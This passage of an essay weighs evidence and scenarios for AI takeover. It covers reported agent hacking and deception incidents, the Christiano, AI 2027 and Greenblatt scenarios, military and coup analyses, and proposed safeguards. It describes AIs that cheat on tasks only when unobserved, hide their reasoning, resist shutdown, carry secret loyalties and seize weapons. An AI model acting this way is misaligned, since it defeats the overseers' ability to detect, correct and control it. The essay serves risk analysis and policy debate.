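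This case also differs from the ones in takeover arguments because OpenAI organised the tests openly. GPT-6.2 contributed the thinking to a project that people ran. It didn't choose the project, find the laboratory or invent a reason for the staff there to cooperate. The results are good evidence about the value of GPT-6.2's thinking, but they don't show whether an AI could get a laboratory to work on something its staff would have refused to make.

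### An early sign or a poor guide

People who expect superior intelligence to be enough for a takeover will see these cases as an early sign. The systems were far from wildly superhuman, yet they organised in large numbers and deceived strangers without being told to. AI went from beating a weakly defended test network to beating a much harder one in about seven months. On this view, the failures aren't reassuring, because they came from weaknesses that better models wouldn't have. The next agent might write a more convincing request to the maintainer, or choose a less careful maintainer.

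There is also a good case that these attacks are a poor guide to takeover. The agents were trying to pass tests, and the companies and institutes that ran the tests had often removed the usual protections. No AI gained control of territory, an army or an industry. When people discovered the attacks, they could still end the runs, read the agents' reasoning and change the rules for the next test. The agents used other people's computers and could not force anyone to leave them running. Breaking into a network many times faster would not by itself enable them to do so.

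These cases are more convincing as early signs of AI's reach than of its power. After July 2026, it is hard to maintain that AI without a body is confined to its owner's servers or will act against outsiders only if told to. But in none of these cases did AI go from reaching people and machines to overruling those who resisted. Extending the trend in hacking scores doesn't show that it could, because the scores measure how well AI gets into systems that nobody is fighting to keep control of.

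Another weakness of incidents as evidence about much more capable AI is that people can report only the ones they notice. A perfectly hidden attack looks the same as no attack. If reports became rarer as models improved, the models might be behaving better or hiding their misbehavior better. Anthropic's search of its transcripts reduces this uncertainty for present models, whose reasoning people can mostly read, but it would help much less with a system that could disguise its reasoning.

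Tests of ability avoid part of this problem because success, such as breaking into Zero Energy, is hard to fake. AISI called its network result "a floor, not a ceiling". Failure is less informative, since a later model, or the same one with more time, might succeed. Tests of willingness are least reliable for very capable systems, which may recognise that they are being tested, as GPT-6 Astra often seemed to.

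Some future incidents would be much stronger evidence for the sufficiency claim than any so far. For example, an AI might keep its copies running for weeks while its owners tried to shut them down, or secretly hire people for a long project they would have refused if they had understood it. It might take over a factory or a power station and keep control of it after the staff noticed. A sceptic would have more reason for confidence if well-defended organisations repeatedly faced the best available models, running without safeguards, and regained control each time.

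## Takeover scenarios and the difficulty of seizing military force

No AI has yet had to hold power against an army, so every account of how one might do so is hypothetical. The best-known account is *AI 2027*. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said that plenty of people talked about how an AI takeover could happen, but his group knew of no good scenario that followed events from start to finish in a way they found plausible. Anyone who writes such a scenario has to decide who controls the weapons at the end and how they got them.

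### Where the force comes from

Christiano described his scenario in November 2026, in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and in his interview with Patel. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover. AI systems would "call the shots" on Earth as people do now, and anyone who tried to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as one ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

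In his account, the danger begins when an AI company loses control of its models during an intelligence explosion. He thinks the AI could then recruit human allies outside the company and play people with conflicting goals against each other, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. If a government then tried to shut the AI down, the public might not know whether AI was causing the trouble or whether the government or a technology company was abusing AI.

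Christiano told Patel that the chance of a takeover in the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. Over three years, he puts it near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). He also gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his figures imply that a superintelligence built in the next year would have roughly a 30% chance of taking over before the year ended. The implied chance could be higher, because his 10% estimate seems to include the possibility that developers slow down.

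These numbers are one expert's judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same scenario in 2016, except for the timing. Recent progress seems to have changed Christiano's view of when AI could take over much more than his view of how.

A takeover in 2027 would happen in a world with few useful robots. Christiano's scenario therefore relies more than the others discussed here on the claim that a superintelligence could take over by using people and the machines they already have.

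*AI 2027* allows much more time for building. 80,000 Hours called it a narrative forecast of AGI by 2027 and takeover by 2030, and said that about a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks. The story has two endings. In the one that leads to takeover, the United States and China race each other, and their governments let superintelligent AI direct a vast programme to build factories and robots. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that the AI systems running the two countries' militaries then cooperate to disempower both governments. She adds that two misaligned systems might do this even if they had different goals. The AI kills everyone in 2030, after it has been superintelligent for more than two years and people have spent much of that time helping it build.

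Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects that such stories contain tens of thousands of words on computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on how everyone dies. Kaveh argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that somebody would probably notice the preparations for a coordinated global attack. An earlier essay, *a critique of ai takeover scenarios*, also criticised discussions of takeover for neglecting practical obstacles. Kaveh's objection is stronger against extinction by 2030 than against takeover, because in *AI 2027* people lose control of their armies before the killing starts, and would have lost it even if the factories had taken twenty years.

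In the scenario Greenblatt described on the Dwarkesh Podcast, AI systems start by cheating on their tasks. When companies catch the cheating, they train the systems to stop, but training also rewards any cheating that nobody notices. Over time the AIs may learn to cheat only when people can't find out. Meanwhile they take over more of the work at AI companies and develop technology that people don't understand, which makes their cheating harder to detect. Eventually large teams of superhuman AIs want high scores above all, and taking control of the world is a reliable way to get them. One AI tries to take control, and others decide it is a good time to join. The AIs are already running a robot army, so they don't have to steal weapons or recruit soldiers.

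Patel doubted that people would let things go so far. He expected smaller disasters first, perhaps an AI that killed a thousand people to increase a company's quarterly profits, and thought that society would then insist on a solution. Greenblatt agreed that warnings could become increasingly serious, but thought that the United States and China might carry on because each feared the other, or that companies might make the incidents rarer without removing their cause. He also thought it plausible that careful, ordinary engineering would be enough to prevent this, and that people would be in too much of a hurry to do it.

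The title of a recent LessWrong post, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, gives the most direct military route. Jake Steckler, a former US Army company commander, treats it as a summary of the field. He writes in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) that in the most common version, armed forces build AI-enabled drones and other weapons and hand control of them to AI, which then uses them against people.

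| Scenario | Physical means the AI uses | How it gets them | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Human allies | It recruits people and exploits their disagreements | Possibly within a year |
| *AI 2027* | Factories and robots | Governments let it build them | By 2030 |
| Greenblatt | A robot army and much of the economy | Companies and armies put AI in charge | Probably after 2029 |
| Killer robots | Autonomous weapons | Armed forces hand over control | Once AI controls enough weapons |

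In every scenario except Christiano's, people provide the machines, so how quickly armies hand control to AI matters as much as how intelligent the AI is.

### What a detailed story can show

A good scenario can show that the steps in a route to takeover fit together and that none of them is impossible. This is a useful reply to anyone who thinks software could never overpower a government. It also gives critics specific assumptions to dispute, such as the number of drones an army will have in 2029.

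A scenario's coherence is weak evidence that it will happen. *AI 2027* has two endings that branch from the same starting point, and the one in which people keep control is also coherent. Details can mislead readers, because each one makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as written. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. Another judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its event was a special case of the first group's.

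AI takeover could be likely even if each scenario for it is improbable, because there may be many scenarios. But many of them include the same step of gaining hard power.

### Steckler's case against a military takeover

Steckler takes the July 2026 hacking incidents seriously, but doubts that they are early signs of AI overthrowing governments by force. For that to happen, he argues, AI would have to want to do it, it would have to be physically able to defeat or deter armed forces, and people would have to be careless enough to give it that power. He grants the first condition for the sake of argument.

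He then considers how AI could get hard power. It could take control of armies' existing weapons. It could get new ones by building or taking over factories, or by persuading enough people to make weapons for it. Or it could convince armies not to fight, by getting leaders to order them to stand down or by controlling something so dangerous that nobody dared to resist. An AI might combine these approaches.

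Taking over existing weapons is hard because people operate nearly all of them. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, spread over some 80 countries and territories. It also has thousands of aircraft and tanks, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. Most of this equipment is physically guarded and not connected to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

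Drones depend on people more than their reputation suggests. Those that armies call "AI-enabled" mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI, which does one job and can't plan a war. People also have to switch on the small ones and launch the large ones from catapults. AI could take over the US military by controlling its weapons only if the country first replaced much of its arsenal with machines that don't yet exist.

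Steckler expects this to be slow because the armed forces find it hard to adopt technology even when it is better and already available. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft in 1986 and was still flying it almost forty years later. Competing budgets, careers and political interests slow adoption. Building factories and machines would take more time, and Steckler thinks people would become increasingly alert to the risks of AI in the meantime.

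He accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any one of these obstacles, but he bases his conclusion on how unlikely it is that every necessary event will happen. This is a reasonable way to assess a long chain of events, though the result depends on whether the obstacles are independent.

Suppose an AI attempting a takeover has to get past five obstacles and has a 26% chance of getting past each. If they are independent, the chance of getting past all five is about 0.1%. But the 26% might be an average of two different futures. In one, which has a 20% chance of happening, AI is so capable and governments are in such a hurry that it gets past each obstacle 90% of the time. In the other, it gets past each only 10% of the time. Across both futures, the chance of getting past all five is about 12%, or a hundred times higher. The numbers are invented, but an AI that gets past one real obstacle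 is probably more likely to get past the others. A government desperate enough to let AI command its drones would probably also build the factories AI asked for.

### Why armies might hand over control anyway

The main reason to expect armies to change comes from Cotra, who argues that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already rely on AI to find and repair security holes fast enough. If drones could hunt down anyone in the world, police might need drones to stop murders. Cotra expects that every country's military will eventually depend entirely on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries.

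Steckler quotes a later essay in which Cotra connects this dependence to takeover. A swarm of rogue agents could first gain full control of an AI company and the systems it was developing. If governments and armies depended on those systems by then, the agents could use the systems to seize hard power. They would get into the company by hacking and then use the armed forces' own weapons.

Steckler's historical examples show how armies behave when nothing forces them to hurry, but armies at war seem able to change their equipment within a few years. The US Army still had horses and only a few hundred tanks in 1940, yet American factories built tens of thousands of tanks by 1945. Ukraine had few small attack drones when Russia invaded in 2022 and was making more than a million a year by 2024.

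But people flew nearly all of those Ukrainian drones. An army can buy machines quickly without letting them decide whom to attack, and commanders have good reasons not to let them, since they want weapons that obey them and are held responsible when weapons kill the wrong people. Cotra's argument is most convincing for tasks where a person is too slow, such as shooting down a swarm of incoming drones. It is less convincing for deciding where to send an armoured division, because an hour's delay there seldom loses a war. An army could depend completely on AI to shoot down drones and still have human tank crews.

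But those crews might not save a government. To resist, they would have to know that a takeover was happening and whom to fight. Christiano's point about confusion applies here, because a tank's commander may not know whose orders to trust even if the tank is safe from hackers. Steckler's own list includes persuading armies to stand down, which doesn't require AI to control any weapons. However, soldiers across a huge organisation would have to believe the same false story for long enough, and some of them would probably ask questions.

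Armies also change slowly, which makes a takeover by military robots hard to reconcile with a very fast intelligence explosion. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it during 2027, the armed forces will end that year with nearly the same equipment as now. Steckler's objection is therefore strong against a takeover by killer robots in the next year or two, but weaker against one in 2035, when armies may have had several years to buy cheap autonomous weapons and a rival doing the same. A hostile superintelligence that arrived early could also wait while people automated their armies, as the AI does in *AI 2027*. Meanwhile, people might discover its aims, or another company might build an AI able to oppose it.

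Somebody could also gain military power by making better weapons, without any government handing over its army. Today's leading AI companies are only a few months apart, but Cotra thinks that a few months could become an enormous difference in capability during an intelligence explosion. A company that kept its best AI to itself might then design weapons that threatened the US military, though it would still need to build them. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the LessWrong user nonplus (2026) estimates only about an 8% chance that a small group led by an AI company's leader alone takes control of humanity's future, mainly because governments can see a company becoming too powerful and have the means to stop it. This estimate is about human plotters, but an AI secretly directing a company would face the same problem.

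*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a way for people to lose control without any contest of force. States have had to take some account of their citizens because they needed them as workers and taxpayers. If AI did the work and taxes on AI profits paid for the government, that need would weaken. Companies that had profited from replacing workers could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make further replacement easier. No AI would have to plan any of this. Steckler's argument about tanks and bases doesn't count against this scenario, since the army would never receive an order to fight. But the scenario requires a good deal of automation, so it gives no reason to expect people to lose control before robots are common.

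### Coups without soldiers

Past coups can show how much soldiers' cooperation helps in seizing a government. In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants refused to work for him, the trade unions called a general strike, and he fled after four days. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. But in 1973 most of Chile's armed forces followed their commanders and overthrew an elected president.

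Even dictators need soldiers to use force for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this check. A head of state who could replace all these people with AI loyal only to him would no longer need their support. Strikes would also be much less effective, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but think competition could push them into using these weapons without proper safeguards.

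Suppose a coup needs ten military units, and each unit's human commander independently has an 80% chance of obeying an illegal order. The chance that all ten obey is only about 11%. If copies of one AI with the same 80% chance of obeying command the units, they would all obey or all refuse, so the chance that all ten obey is 80%. An AI that reliably obeyed the law could be a better safeguard than ten human officers, but a single mistake or act of sabotage in training could affect every unit.

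Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might have a model trained to serve him while pretending to serve the public. Military robots based on that model could pass security tests and carry out a coup after the army deployed them. Or a few officials might get sole access to AI that is superhuman at strategy, persuasion and designing weapons, and use it to gain power until they could stage a coup.

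#### What carries over to AI takeover

The study is about people who use AI to seize power, which is a different danger from AI that seizes power for itself. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a post that introduces the study, describes how similar the two are. Both begin with superhuman AI, but in a coup the AI seizes power for a small group that controls it, while in a takeover the AI is misaligned and seizes power for itself.

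The argument about soldiers applies almost unchanged to AI takeover. If machines do the fighting, there are no soldiers to refuse an order, whether it comes from a president or from the AI. Secret loyalty also resembles misalignment, since in both cases a system behaves well in tests and later pursues a hidden aim. An inspection method that could detect one might also detect the other.

A president plotting to seize power already has legal authority, and many soldiers and officials will assume that his orders are lawful. He can openly choose which AI the army buys and whom it obeys. A misaligned AI has no such authority, so it must either act in somebody's name or wait until people have put it in charge. But it could gain weapons without an ambitious president, through an ordinary, well-meant decision to automate air defence.

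The estimates for the two dangers aren't interchangeable either. nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Better methods for making AI obedient would reduce the risk of AI takeover but might make coups easier.

A coup might also turn into an AI takeover. A ruler who had replaced his soldiers with AI would have nobody left to restrain it, and he might find out only afterwards that it had been pursuing its own goals all along.

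### Slowing AI research or limiting military AI

In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) explains why Christiano wants to pause algorithm research until companies can protect it from theft. If American companies later decided that their AI was too dangerous and slowed down, an adversary could steal the models or the research and race ahead. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithm research. He thinks fixing this would take at least some months, possibly six to twelve.

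The lectures included a broader version of the proposal. According to Gibbs, Christiano wants to slow down now until there is "the infrastructure to slow down later", by which he means not training bigger, smarter models, rather than giving up AI. He is particularly afraid that important AI technology will reach an adversary before the United States decides that continuing is unsafe. The United States would then have to either continue with something it considered dangerous or watch another country do so.

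Such a pause makes most sense if intelligence could be enough for takeover, because it would delay more intelligent models. If armies and factories are what protect people, a delay of six to twelve months achieves less, and armed forces could spend that time automating weapons with existing models. But the proposal would be worth considering even if Christiano's 10% were several times too high, since better security is useful in almost any future and he is asking for only months. Getting companies to agree is harder. Christiano admits that few people share his view, though he thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

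Steckler would rather focus on the military, where he thinks poorly controlled AI already threatens people on a large scale without any takeover. He also expects policymakers and national security professionals to dismiss dramatic takeover stories but listen to warnings about weapons that malfunction. He says many remedies for nearer risks would also reduce the more extreme ones. For example, requiring a person to approve each strike could prevent an accidental attack and would make it harder for a hostile AI to use the weapons.

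The overlap has limits. Engineers can look for accidental errors by running a weapon through thousands of trials and counting its mistakes, but an AI that was waiting for a better moment to act would make very few. Protection against takeover also has to work when the AI is actively trying to get around it. If Christiano is right about the next year, AI that works through people could take over long before armies have many autonomous weapons to regulate.

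Cotra proposes two rules for AI companies. They would have to sell outsiders any model they used internally, so that no company could keep a vastly superior AI to itself. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them otherwise. A third party would check that companies complied. She is less keen on keeping several companies equally advanced, partly because a closer race leaves less time for safety work. Her first rule has a similar drawback, since selling a misaligned model widely would give it access to more people and machines. The second would help against both coups and AI takeover if training worked well enough for the models to obey the law even when they had the power to break it.

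Davidson and colleagues want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, watch the leading AI projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They want AI companies to check their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with more than one group. Buying from several suppliers is a sound defence against a chief executive who has corrupted one company's models. It protects against AI takeover only if the suppliers' models don't cooperate with each other, and in *AI 2027* the American and Chinese systems do. To guard against this, an army would have to keep enough weapons that only people could operate, and enough people who knew how to operate them.
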